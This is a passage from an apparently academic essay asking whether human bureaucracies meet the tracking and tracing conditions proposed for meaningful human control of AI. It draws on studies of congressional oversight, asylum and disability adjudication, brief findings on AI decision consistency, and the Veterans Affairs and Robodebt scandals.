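improper payment rate = agency + year + β × (hearing this year) + γ × (years since last hearing) + error.

The agency term accounts for lasting differences in rates between agencies, and the year term removes anything that affects all agencies at once, such as a recession or a new law. The model then compares the change in an agency's rate after one of its officials testifies with the change at agencies whose officials did not. γ is of most interest because reforms to payment systems take years.

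The rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points in each year after a hearing for whole agencies, and by about 0.17 points a year for individual programmes within agencies. In the year of the hearing itself, the estimated rate rose, although this estimate is very imprecise. Ban and Hill think that officials who have just faced a committee look harder for errors and find more of them. Longer hearings or more witnesses did not clearly produce better results.

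The size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. When Ban and Hill compared the average rate in all the years after a hearing with the rate before, instead of assuming a steady decline, they found a drop of 1.5 points, about a quarter of the mean rate in 2021. But a newer technique, which avoids using agencies that have already had a hearing as a comparison group, gave very imprecise estimates and no sign of a substantial effect. The study's evidence that hearings work may therefore depend on the choice of estimator.

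Meanwhile the government's overall record did not improve. The mean error rate across the programmes that had to audit their payments was 4.0% in 2005 and 5.9% in 2021. The set of programmes reporting changed over time, and an agency that searches more thoroughly will report more errors, so the rise doesn't show that officials became more careless. Ban and Hill tried to adjust for the changing set of programmes and still found no lasting fall. Rates dipped in the early 2010s and then climbed again.

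Other instruments did no better. Instructions in House Appropriations Committee reports had no clear effect. Letters from individual legislators rarely raised payment problems, which were the subject of only 80 of 34,419 contacts with eleven agencies. Legislators mostly write to agencies about their own constituents and districts.

### Why the two studies sound so different

Feinstein's study and Ban and Hill's both found that congressional hearings have, on average, a modest effect in the intended direction. Feinstein presents his results as a correction to people who think Congress is in decline, while Ban and Hill conclude that Congress's prospects of controlling the modern bureaucracy are in doubt.

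Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the effect with. Feinstein was arguing against the view that hearings are theatre, and any reliable effect is enough to refute that. Ban and Hill wanted to know whether Congress gets what it asks for, and improper payments of a quarter of a trillion dollars a year suggest that it does not. Their example of a highway construction programme shows how much the framing matters. In 2021 the programme made $697 million in improper payments on outlays of $49 billion, a rate of 1.41%. Their programme-level estimate, which they round to 0.2 points, implies $99 million less. That reduction of about 14% is not far from Feinstein's 18.5%, but Ban and Hill draw attention to the $598 million that would be left. Feinstein's article would have been more pessimistic if it had stressed that a third of infractions recur even after a hearing.

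The studies also examined different problems. Some of Feinstein's infractions had simple remedies, like having eight analysts review one another's work. Improper payments have persisted for a quarter of a century despite every remedy, and Ban and Hill chose them because they are comparable across agencies, not because they are typical. Ban and Hill suspect that oversight would work even less well where the legislature and the executive disagree. That is plausible, but Feinstein found no discernible difference between united and divided government.

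For the tracking condition, how far an agency remains from what its principals want matters more than how much it improves. An agency that improves by 14% after every reprimand might still respond far too little, while one that barely reacts to hearings might already be doing nearly what its principals want. Judging whether an agency meets the condition therefore requires knowing what errors remain.

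### Disobedience or incapacity?

Very few improper payments look like officials defying Congress. According to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the main causes are agencies failing to obtain the information they need, information being inaccessible or nonexistent, and applicants supplying too little documentation. The Treasury has had the worst rate of any large agency, with more than one dollar in five improper, because its tax service struggles to confirm who is entitled to a tax credit for low-income workers. Some of the money may still reach the right people, since a payment also counts as improper when officials skip a required check.

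The theory of delegation usually treats officials as wanting a different policy or less work. But officials may also be unable to do what is asked of them, and hearings are badly suited to fixing that. A committee can make an official care more about errors, but that doesn't give him access to a family's payslips.

Tracking doesn't depend on the staff's motives. A disobedient agency fails to track reasons, because it would do the same whatever Congress wanted. An agency that cannot verify incomes fails to track facts, because it would have paid the applicant even if she had been ineligible. A defender of the demandingness objection can therefore count incapacity as a failure of tracking without showing that officials are rebellious.

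Motives matter when people look for a remedy or for somebody to hold responsible. A minister can discipline caseworkers who ignore an instruction. But if caseworkers can't follow it with the systems they have, the power to change things belongs to whoever sets the budget and writes the eligibility rules, which in the United States is largely Congress.

An agency that makes some improper payments may still be tracking what Congress wants. Congress could require proof of every condition before a payment goes out, but people would wait longer, and some who qualify would give up. Ban and Hill give the hypothetical example of a Congress that tolerates 10% improper payments in disaster relief, where speed matters, but only 2% in loans to small businesses. A legislator who demands fewer errors at a hearing may also have voted for quick payments and a small administrative budget. An agency that balances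 these aims is responding to all her reasons, including some that she doesn't mention at the hearing. If it instead delayed relief for a year to eliminate every error, it would be tracking those reasons badly.

The rates are also less damning than the totals. Weighted by spending, the mean in 2021 was almost 8%, so about 92 of every 100 dollars in these programmes went out as the rules required. The figure covers only the programmes that Congress and the executive consider at risk. Without an agreed threshold, nobody can prove that 92% is enough. But it would be strange to say that an office fails to respond to its principals' reasons when it pays out nine dollars in ten correctly, under rules it did not write.

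### Do this, do that

Presidents, unlike Congress, sit at the top of the hierarchy, but Harry Truman doubted that this gave them much control. Shortly before Dwight Eisenhower succeeded him, Truman predicted that the former general would sit at his desk and say "Do this! Do that!", and that nothing would happen. The political scientist Richard Neustadt reported the remark in *Presidential Power* (1960), where he argued that a president's real power is the power to persuade. The remark has become the standard illustration of how loosely presidents steer agencies, though one outgoing president's frustration is weak evidence about how agencies behave.

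The numbers give some support to his pessimism. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, while the federal government has about two million civilian employees, so each appointee would have to supervise some 500 people. But presidents also have a White House office that, since the 1980s, has reviewed major proposed regulations and sent back those that failed its cost-benefit analysis. This review is a stronger control than a hearing because an agency that must ask before it acts loses the advantage of moving first, which McCubbins lists as a condition for agencies to get their own way.

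Presidents also issue executive orders, which are formal instructions to the agencies. Joshua Kennedy's 2015 article on whether agencies respond to these orders takes its title from Truman's words. For *By Executive Order* (2021), Andrew Rudalevige studied more than 500 orders issued since the 1930s and over 200 that presidents never issued. He found that agencies often help write the orders they later carry out. The White House circulates drafts, officials object or propose changes, and some drafts are abandoned.

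This makes compliance hard to interpret. An agency that drafts an order, gets the president's signature and then obeys has complied perfectly, even if it would have done the same thing whatever he wanted and so was not tracking him. A list of disobeyed orders also omits any draft that was dropped because officials explained that it couldn't work, even though the president didn't get his way. If he changed his mind for good reasons, the officials served him well.

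Barack Obama's November 2009 order on improper payments provides a rough check on whether presidential orders change results. It told agencies to publish information about their errors every year and to name an official who would be accountable for them. According to Ban and Hill, the government-wide rate then fell from around 5% to about 3.75% in 2013, the largest improvement in their data, before rising again after 2016. The president can't be given all the credit, because Congress passed a statute on the same subject within months, and later orders and statutes were not followed by similar improvements. Agencies can apparently write the reports and name the official as ordered while the result the president wanted improves only slightly or temporarily.

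### A parliamentary comparison

American agencies are hard to steer partly because they have several principals who can block one another. In Britain the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so a department has less opportunity to rely on one principal for protection from another. But British ministers bring in fewer people of their own, somewhat over a hundred special advisers across the whole government, and otherwise depend on permanent officials whom they did not choose and ordinarily cannot dismiss.

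The British system also lets the head of a department ask the minister for a written direction if he believes that a spending plan is improper or poor value for money. Once she gives it, he carries out the plan, but she is responsible for it, and everyone can see afterwards that the decision was hers. An American agency caught between a president and a congressional committee has no equally simple way to settle which of them it is following.

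Clearer lines of command have not removed these errors in Britain. The British benefits department estimates that in recent years it has overpaid roughly 3% to 4% of its spending because of fraud and mistakes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the American ones, because the definitions differ. But it is consistent with the suspicion that such errors depend more on what an office can find out about claimants than on whether its staff obey.

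### The power to fire

Recent debate about presidential control in the United States has centered on the power to dismiss officials. The Federal Trade Commission has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, and by statute a president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired both Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. The dismissal letters said that their continued service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities".

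On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the Court held the restriction unconstitutional and overruled nearly all of a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect such officials, leaving an exception only for agencies that exercise no executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that these officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", as quoted in *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026), a report by the progressive news site Common Dreams.

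The case was about the heads of agencies. Career officials have separate protections, which the executive has also been narrowing. In an order of January 2025, Trump revived a plan from his first term to move officials in posts that influence policy into a category with far weaker protection against dismissal. The government's personnel office estimated that the change would affect about 50,000 positions (2% of the workforce), and it issued the final rule in February 2026. By that estimate, the great majority of caseworkers, inspectors and clerks would not be affected.

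Supporters of these changes assume that officials who can lose their jobs will do as the president wishes. That is a reasonable guess. Feinstein allows that personnel changes might explain part of the effect of hearings, and Ban and Hill cite research that treats appointments as a source of influence over agencies. But the ruling is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on agencies' decisions, and older evidence gives reasons for caution. Truman fired General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly opposing his policy in the Korean War. Neustadt saw the firing as a sign of weakness, because a president has to dismiss a commander only after failing to direct him.

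Putting political appointees in charge may also make agencies less competent. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), David Lewis found that federal programmes run by political appointees received lower grades in the executive's own evaluation system than those run by career managers. Firing can replace an unwilling official with a willing one, but where the obstacle is missing data or an old computer system, as with many improper payments, the new official will still have to deal with it, and with less experience.

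The power to fire also favours one principal, the president, over another, Congress. When Congress gave FTC commissioners fixed terms, it wanted them to apply the statute without fear of the president. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the majority was turning the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". If she is right, an agency could become better at tracking the president and worse at tracking the legislature. Roberts would reply that the constitution makes the president the relevant principal for executive work. The tracking condition provides no basis for choosing between these two views.

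### How much tracking is there?

Studies of hearings and orders measure their added effect on an agency that already does roughly what a statute tells it to do, so they make legislatures and presidents look weaker than they are. The Treasury pays a tax credit to low-paid workers only because Congress created it, and if Congress raised the amount next year, millions of payments would change. Nobody doubts this, so nobody runs a regression to establish it, but it is the kind of counterfactual response to the legislature's reasons that tracking requires. The threat of a hearing probably has some effect too, but neither Feinstein nor Ban and Hill could measure it, because agencies are always under that threat.

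"Loosely steered" and "not tracking" are different findings. There is good evidence that agencies are loosely steered. They miss deadlines, repeat about a third of their criticized failings even after a public rebuke, and respond weakly to demands that are costly to meet. The evidence that they aren't tracking is much weaker, at least on the principal reading and with any forgiving threshold. The "never" in the objection's first premise would require a threshold so high that an agency fails by getting 8% of its spending wrong. A defender of the objection who sets the threshold that high also has to explain why anyone should accept it for AI-staffed organizations.

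Human agencies have more trouble with another part of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition, that a system respond to human reasons *demonstrably and verifiably*. For most of the time Congress has supervised a large bureaucracy, nobody could demonstrate whether its supervision worked, and able scholars drew opposite conclusions from Congress's silence. Ban and Hill needed twenty years of audited payments and a goal everyone agreed on to produce an estimate, and that estimate disappears with one change of method. Most agency work has no such measure, so agencies may be tracking their principals' reasons rather well in areas where no one could prove it.

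Agency-wide rates can also hide a great deal about individual cases. A legislature that sees only the total can't tell whether an office that pays 92% of its money correctly makes its errors more or less at random or mainly on the claimants of a few unusually strict or lenient officials.

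## Do decisions depend on the case or on the official?

If one caseworker in a benefits office would pay a disability claim and another would refuse it, the claimant's income depends on who gets the file. Applied to a single decision, tracking means that the outcome should change if a relevant fact changes, for instance if the claimant missed her assessment because she was in hospital, but not if only the official changes.

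If two conscientious caseworkers would decide the same case differently, that is not a failure on the staff reading, since each decision follows the moral reasons of the caseworker who makes it. It is much harder to excuse on the principal reading. A legislature that creates a disability benefit wants disabled people to receive it, and which official handles a claim is no reason to pay or refuse it.

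### How routines become policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public in effect make policy, because the public experiences their routines as the policy, whatever the legislature intended. These officials usually have more cases than they can handle properly, and their goals are vague or contradictory, such as helping everyone in need while preventing abuse. Their superiors cannot watch most of their work, and their clients often have nowhere else to go. Officials cope through routines such as making people wait, sorting them into a few familiar types, concentrating on cases that are likely to go well, and lowering their own idea of what the job requires.

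In the benefits office, the law requires caseworkers to ask for an explanation before they stop a payment. A caseworker with sixty files to close by Friday may send a standard letter, wait a week, and stop the payment if nobody replies. This routine cuts off claimants who miss the letter because they are in hospital, although neither the minister nor the legislature chose that result.

If every caseworker uses this routine, they will agree with one another and all miss the same fact. If each has a different routine, the outcome will depend on which caseworker handles the case. Comparing caseworkers can reveal differences between their routines, but not a mistake they all make.

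### Asylum claims

Comparing officials' decisions is difficult when the officials see different kinds of people. A caseworker who seems strict may have received weaker claims. Random assignment avoids this problem because, over many cases, each official should receive roughly the same mix.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) takes advantage of the fact that clerks and administrators within each American office hand out asylum cases without regard to their merits. Applicants must show persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, on grounds such as religion or political opinion. Asylum officers hear many claims first, and immigration judges hear claims that officers refer to them or that people raise when facing deportation. The study covered 133,000 decisions by 884 officers and 140,000 by 225 judges, as well as appeals.

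Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. In a regional asylum office labelled Region H, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0%, for an officer who decided 273 of their claims, to 68%.

Other offices were far more consistent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted officers as outliers if their grant rates were more than 50% above or below their office's mean rate. Across the main refugee-producing countries, 1 of 64 officers was an outlier in Region D, compared with 27 of 53 in Region H. This measure exaggerates the contrast, because Region D's mean was 62%, so an outlier there had to grant fewer than 31% or more than 93% of claims, while in Region H, where the mean was 26%, the limits were 13% and 39%. But Regions A and G had similar means, 35% and 38%, and 6% of officers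 were outliers in Region A, compared with 35% in Region G. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think that training, supervision and quality checks could well explain why some offices did better.

Chance also produces outliers. The regional comparisons for Chinese claims included officers who had decided as few as 25. Region H granted 15% of these claims, and an officer there with exactly average standards and only 25 cases would be an outlier about a quarter of the time. But about 60% of the region's officers were outliers. An average officer's chance of granting none of 273 claims would be far below one in a billion.

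Large differences between judges have persisted. TRAC (2025), a research project that publishes data on American immigration courts, found that judges in San Francisco granted between 4.8% and 97.1% of asylum claims over the six years to August 2025. In New York in 2007, according to TRAC, judges' denial rates ranged from 9.5% to 91.6%. These raw rates are weaker evidence than the comparison of Colombians in Miami because they mix nationalities. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) adds that a judge's rate also reflects the types of cases on the docket, whether applicants are detained, and current policy.

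Random assignment makes judges' cases comparable only within an office, so differences between cities may reflect who lives there. Even within an office, assignment isn't perfectly random. Some courts send unaccompanied children's cases to a particular judge, administrators reassign some cases by hand to balance workloads, and a case that returns to the court generally goes back to the judge who had it before. These exceptions could distort small differences, but they could hardly explain a gap of 83 percentage points between two judges hearing Colombians' cases in the same building.

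### What two grant rates can prove

Suppose that, given the same 100 claims, official A would grant 20 and official B would grant 60. They disagree least if B would grant all 20 of the claims that A would grant. B would then also grant 40 that A would refuse, so the outcome depends on the official in at least 40 cases. They disagree most if B would refuse all 20, because they would then differ on those 20 and on the 60 that B would grant, for a total of 80 cases.

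Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, examined how much decision rates can reveal about disagreement between judges. If p and q are the rates at which two judges grant claims from the same pool, and d is the share of cases in which they would disagree, Fischman shows that

|p − q| ≤ d ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

The rate at which two judges would disagree, d, usually can't be observed, because each case goes to only one judge. The US Supreme Court is an exception, because its justices vote on the same cases. Between 2000 and 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. These rates alone imply that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%. Equal rates are little evidence of agreement, since two judges who each grant half of all claims might agree about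 every case or about none.

In a draft of the article, Fischman applied this reasoning to 2,593 Chinese asylum claims in New York in 2003, where judges' grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. He estimated that between 29% and 52% of the outcomes would have changed if each claim had gone to a different judge. He counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as refusals, because applicants were more likely to give up when they were assigned a judge who rarely granted asylum. Studies that leave out these claims may therefore compare judges whose remaining cases are no longer alike.

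### Disability claims

Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, found a similar but smaller effect in American disability insurance. In state offices, computer programs assign most new claims to the next available examiner, though staff sometimes manually send urgent cases to specialists. Maestas and colleagues compared applicants whose examiners had different allowance rates, and checked who was receiving benefits up to six years later, after any appeals.

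They estimate that for 23% of applicants, whether they ultimately received benefits depended on who first examined the claim. These applicants were disproportionately likely to be young, have low past earnings, or have a mental illness. The calculation assumes that examiners would rank claims in the same order and differ only in how strict they are. If examiners also rank claims differently, the true share is probably higher, because the difference between their grant rates would understate how often they disagree.

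Audits of improper payments would largely miss this problem. A payment counts as proper if the official followed the rules, even when a colleague following the same rules would have refused it. An agency could therefore pay out 92% of its money correctly even if the outcome for nearly a quarter of applicants depended on which examiner they got.

Applicants who lose can eventually ask for a hearing before a judge within the agency, where the outcome can again depend on which judge they get. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimates that a claim that was average in every respect analyzed could be as much as 46 percentage points more likely to succeed before a lenient judge (95th percentile) than before a strict one (5th percentile). The estimate relies on statistical adjustment, so the judges' claims may still have differed in ways the data did not record. The gap narrowed by 5 percentage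 points between 2007 and 2015, which agency officials attributed to training and better quality checks. But the agency had not evaluated whether its five types of quality review worked, and it cut back two of them in 2016 to move staff onto the backlog.

### Does it matter whom the official serves?

An official's decisions may also vary with the politics of the country's leaders. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched American federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found that the party mix of career civil servants barely changes under a new president, so many of them spend years working for a president of the other party. To see whether this mismatch affects their work, they studied procurement officers, whose results are relatively easy to measure because each contract starts with an expected cost.

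Spenkuch and colleagues used about 1.08 million contracts for services and works, handled by more than 15,000 officers. They compared each officer's contracts under one president with the same officer's contracts under another, in a model that can be written as

cost overrun = officer + month + β × (same party as the president) + error.

As in Ban and Hill's model, the first two terms remove lasting differences and anything that affects everyone at once. When the officer's party was out of power, overruns were higher by about 1% of the initial contract value, or about 6% of the average overrun. On a contract worth $1 million, that would be roughly $10,000 on top of an average overrun of $186,000. The effect was mostly in contracts above $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more, and it appeared around both the Bush–Obama and Obama–Trump transitions. Officers did not seem to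 receive harder contracts when their party lost. Spenkuch and colleagues suspect that morale explains the difference, because federal employees reported in government surveys that they worked harder and identified more with their organization's mission when their party held the White House.

This effect is small, and it concerns how diligently officers worked more than whether they defied the president. They still did most of their work under presidents they opposed. An officer who disliked a programme might interpret it narrowly or postpone it in ways that don't show up in cost overruns. But for the part of the job that the study measures, which official handles a contract probably matters much more than whether that official voted for the president.

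Immigration courts have recently changed much more. In June 2026, judges denied 94% of asylum cases. The attorney general appoints these judges, and the executive can remove them. TRAC counts 279 judges who resigned or were fired by the administration in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38% of the number serving at the end of fiscal 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*, the president removed judges who granted asylum at high rates.

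Judges who stayed also became stricter. Of 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. The president's power over their jobs may explain part of this, but TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half While Wide Disparities Found* (2025) reports that grant rates were already falling under Joe Biden. New policies and a different mix of cases could also have contributed.

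On the principal reading, the change may suggest that the courts track the president's reasons better than before, but it does not show that they track the facts of each claim. Judges who refuse nearly everyone will mostly agree, whether or not they read the files. If two judges each grant 5.5% of claims, the national rate in June 2026, they can disagree in at most 11 cases out of 100.

### The case for discretion

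Social Security officials told GAO that variation between judges is not surprising, given the complexity of appeals and judges' discretion. The share of disability decisions that depend on what work, if any, a claimant can still do rose from 29% in 2000 to 49% in 2014, and these decisions take more judgment than checking an impairment against a list. No statute can specify how much pain rules out warehouse work, or whether a refugee's hesitation comes from lying or trauma, and an official who applied a mechanical rule to such questions would be predictable but often wrong.

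This is a good argument for letting officials respond to details that no rule mentions. It explains why two similar-looking claims get different decisions, but not why one official grants three times as many claims as another from the same pool. Both officials meet about the same number of people in pain and of liars. If their rates differ over hundreds of cases, they must notice different things or weigh them differently.

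When two officials decide the same case differently, however, one of them may be right. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. When a third judge joins them and decides every case correctly, the court becomes less consistent but makes fewer errors. Differences in grant rates may therefore reflect good judgment by some officials as well as prejudice or carelessness by others.

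Grant rates limit the possible combinations of these explanations but can't separate them. Suppose the officials who grant 20% and 60% of claims each decide half of the cases. If every claim has one correct answer, at least 20% of their decisions must be wrong on average. If neither official is ever wrong, the law must allow either answer in at least 40% of the cases. For the New York judges, Fischman puts the minimum error rate at about 20% and the minimum share of claims that could go either way at about 84%. It is hard to believe that the law and evidence left that many claims open, so some of the variation was probably error. How much depends on what one thinks the law required, which grant rates can't settle.

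People who accept that the variation is excessive still disagree about whether to remove it. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reject enforced quotas for judges and recommend better training and more independent appeals. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky also cautions against drastic responses. A government could make asylum judges more consistent by ordering them to refuse every claim, but their decisions would be worse.

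These studies support the demandingness objection better than the evidence about loosely steered agencies does. Where officials have wide discretion, a substantial minority of outcomes can depend on who decides. On the principal reading, that is a failure of tracking unless the legislature was content with either outcome. But the studies don't show that human bureaucracies never meet the standard. Most disability applicants would have had the same final outcome with any examiner, and some asylum offices were much more consistent than others, even though all had human staff and applied the same law.

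### Are AI decision-makers more consistent?

If an office used the same AI model and instructions at every desk, a claimant's result would not depend on getting a strict or lenient caseworker. Identical claims could still get different decisions, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported that it had given an open model the same prompt 1,000 times, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the calculations varied slightly with how many requests the computer was processing together. After the company changed the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. Even without such a fix, answers with different wording could still reach the same decision.

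Models can also respond to different reasons than officials do. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to American federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent favoured him. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent however sympathetic the defendant was. This counts in the model's favour for someone who wants judges to apply the law strictly, but not for someone who thinks mercy is part of judging.

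Neither test shows that AI staff would decide real asylum or disability claims more consistently than people do. To find out, researchers would have to give the same files repeatedly to AI agents and to several human officials. Doing this with agents is much easier than anything Fischman could do with court records. A tester can submit a file, clear the agent's memory and submit it again, and so measure the rate of disagreement directly instead of estimating it. The tester can also change one fact and keep everything else the same, which is very close to what the tracking condition requires.

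High agreement would not be enough to pass, because an AI office could apply the same wrong test to every claim, as the image classifier did when it relied on snow. A fault in a shared model would also affect every desk at once.

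## When a bureaucracy does harm, can someone answerable be found?

When an office applies the same wrong test to thousands of people, somebody ought to be able to find out who let it happen. Tracing requires at least one human in a position to understand both what the system does and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Two well-known ideas about bureaucracy suggest that large organizations fail this requirement, even though a ministry has thousands of people who might meet it.

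### Many hands and rule by nobody

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. In the benefits office, a lawyer approves a rule, an engineer programs it, a manager sets a savings target and a clerk sends the letters. If the letters ruin people, each of the four can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the other three.

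The traditional solutions are to hold either the person at the top of the hierarchy or the whole organization responsible. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. The minister may have had no way of knowing of the harm, and blaming everyone treats the person who designed the policy like the person who posted the letters. He preferred to judge officials individually, by whether their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse for an official who should have known. Thompson therefore thought that investigators could solve the problem, at least sometimes, by examining one excuse at a time. He returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a chapter in a book that van den Hoven co-edited.

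The structure of American government makes it easier for officials to excuse themselves. According to *The Decline of Collective Responsibility in American Politics* (1980), the constitution divides power so finely that no official, not even the president, is individually responsible for what the government brings about. Officials are therefore always tempted to leave dangerous decisions to someone else.

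In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", an intricate system of bureaus in which no person can be held responsible. She thought it might be the most tyrannical form of government, since even a tyrant can be asked to account for himself. Thompson's problem mainly threatens part (a) of tracing, because the relevant knowledge may be scattered among different people. Arendt's mainly threatens part (b), because officials who think they only apply rules will not see themselves as proper targets of blame.

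But Arendt did not think this excused officials. In a 1964 lecture on personal responsibility under dictatorship, she said that a criminal court tries people rather than systems. If a defendant says he was only a cog, the judge can ask him why he became one. Official inquiries do something similar, and their reports on two scandals show how far this works.

### Waiting lists at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals for military veterans. From 2011 it wanted new patients to see a doctor within 14 days of the date they asked for, and it considered waiting times in managers' performance reviews. Many hospitals had too few doctors to meet this target. Schedulers found that they could appear to meet it by looking up the next free appointment, perhaps three months away, and entering that day as the patient's "desired date", so that the computer recorded no wait.

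The worst known case was in Phoenix, Arizona. In May 2014 the department's inspector general reported that about 1,700 veterans there were waiting for primary care but were not on the official waiting list. A sample of 226 patients had waited an average of 115 days for a first appointment, while the hospital had reported an average of 24. In August he reported that 28 patients had suffered clinically significant delays and that six of them had died, but he could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

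Many people knew about the false dates. In a national audit that summer, 13% of the scheduling staff interviewed said someone had told them to enter a date other than the one the patient wanted. Senior managers in Phoenix knew staff kept unofficial lists. A senior health official in Washington had described the tricks in an April 2010 memo to hospitals and told them to stop. The inspector general had been criticizing the department's waiting-time figures since 2005, and Congress's auditor called them unreliable in 2012.

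Eric Shinseki, the secretary who headed the department, was formally responsible for all this. He said he had trusted reports that he now knew were misleading. The warning that finally led to action came from Samuel Foote, a doctor in Phoenix, who complained to the inspector general in late 2013, then retired and spoke to the press. CNN broadcast the story in April 2014, and Shinseki resigned five weeks later. The department dropped the 14-day target, and Congress paid for more veterans to use private doctors. These changes came about nine years after the inspector general's 2005 report. Congress's auditor put veterans' health care on its list of high-risk programmes in 2015, and it was still there in February 2025.

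The department fired the Phoenix director, Sharon Helman, in November 2014. An administrative judge upheld the dismissal because she had accepted undeclared gifts from a lobbyist, but found that the department had not proved its charge about the waiting lists. He thought it likely that some senior leaders knew or should have known about scheduling problems across the country. Helman later pleaded guilty to filing a false financial disclosure and received probation. In 2016 the department removed three more Phoenix managers.

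The judge's reasoning illustrates the problem of many hands, because the more widely officials knew about the practice, the harder it was to pin it on one of them. But tracing requires only that at least one person meet both parts, even if others share the blame. The managers in Phoenix were at least in a position to meet them, because they ran the hospital and could see that patients were waiting for months. Shinseki plainly met part (b), since he accepted responsibility and resigned. He arguably met part (a) too, because his department's files contained the warnings. A junior scheduler is a weaker candidate. She knew that the date was false, but probably not which patients were getting sicker, and she was following her supervisor's instructions.

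### Dividing by twenty-six

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had understated their earnings. The Human Services department, which paid the benefits, took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in a job from July to December, lost the job, and lived on benefits from January to June, when she correctly reported earning nothing. The calculation spread her wages evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. The department asked people in her position to prove otherwise, sometimes for wages from several years earlier, and demanded money back if they couldn't. The law, however, based her entitlement on what she actually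 earned in each fortnight.

From July 2015 to November 2019, the robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government wrongly collected about $721 million of this, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. News reports have linked the scheme to several suicides.

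Although a computer did the sums, Robodebt is a fair test of a human bureaucracy. The calculation, dividing by 26, was simple enough for anyone to understand, and people designed, approved and defended the scheme and could have switched it off. A Royal Commission, an inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission then examined six people whom the inquiry had referred to it, and its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out in detail what each of them knew.

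In November 2014, when the scheme was still a proposal, knowledge of it was split between two departments. Human Services had designed it, but Social Services was in charge of benefits policy. Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging incomes in this way "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, there is no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, remarked in a hearing reported by SBS that one department kept asking for legal advice without getting it while the other had the advice and didn't share it.

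That split lasted about three months. Had it continued, Robodebt would have resembled the autonomous weapon whose programmers and commanders each have half of what tracing requires. LSJ reports that in January 2015 Human Services told its minister, Marise Payne, that the law might need changing. In February the department sent a memo to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister. The memo, quoted in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*, stated that "legislative change would also be needed". It also made clear that averaging could get people's incomes wrong, since it described how they could correct the result. By signing the memo on 20 February, Morrison authorized the two departments to develop the proposal further.

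A week later, Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for payment integrity, told two officials at Social Services that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the draft for cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he knew averaging would be central to the scheme and intended to mislead the officials. On 25 March a cabinet committee approved the proposal, which mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

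### The alarms

Officials had doubts about the robodebt scheme from the beginning. Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, raised concerns in 2014 about the lack of testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). Other staff told the Royal Commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer in the department, questioned the scheme's legality in 2017, as InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports.

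By the end of 2016, public complaints were loud enough for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, to open an inquiry. McCubbins and Schwartz called oversight prompted by complaints a "fire alarm" and thought it kept agencies in line. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, stopped it from working in this case. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first reply to the Ombudsman. In its second reply, the department claimed that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging and that the old advice concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully.

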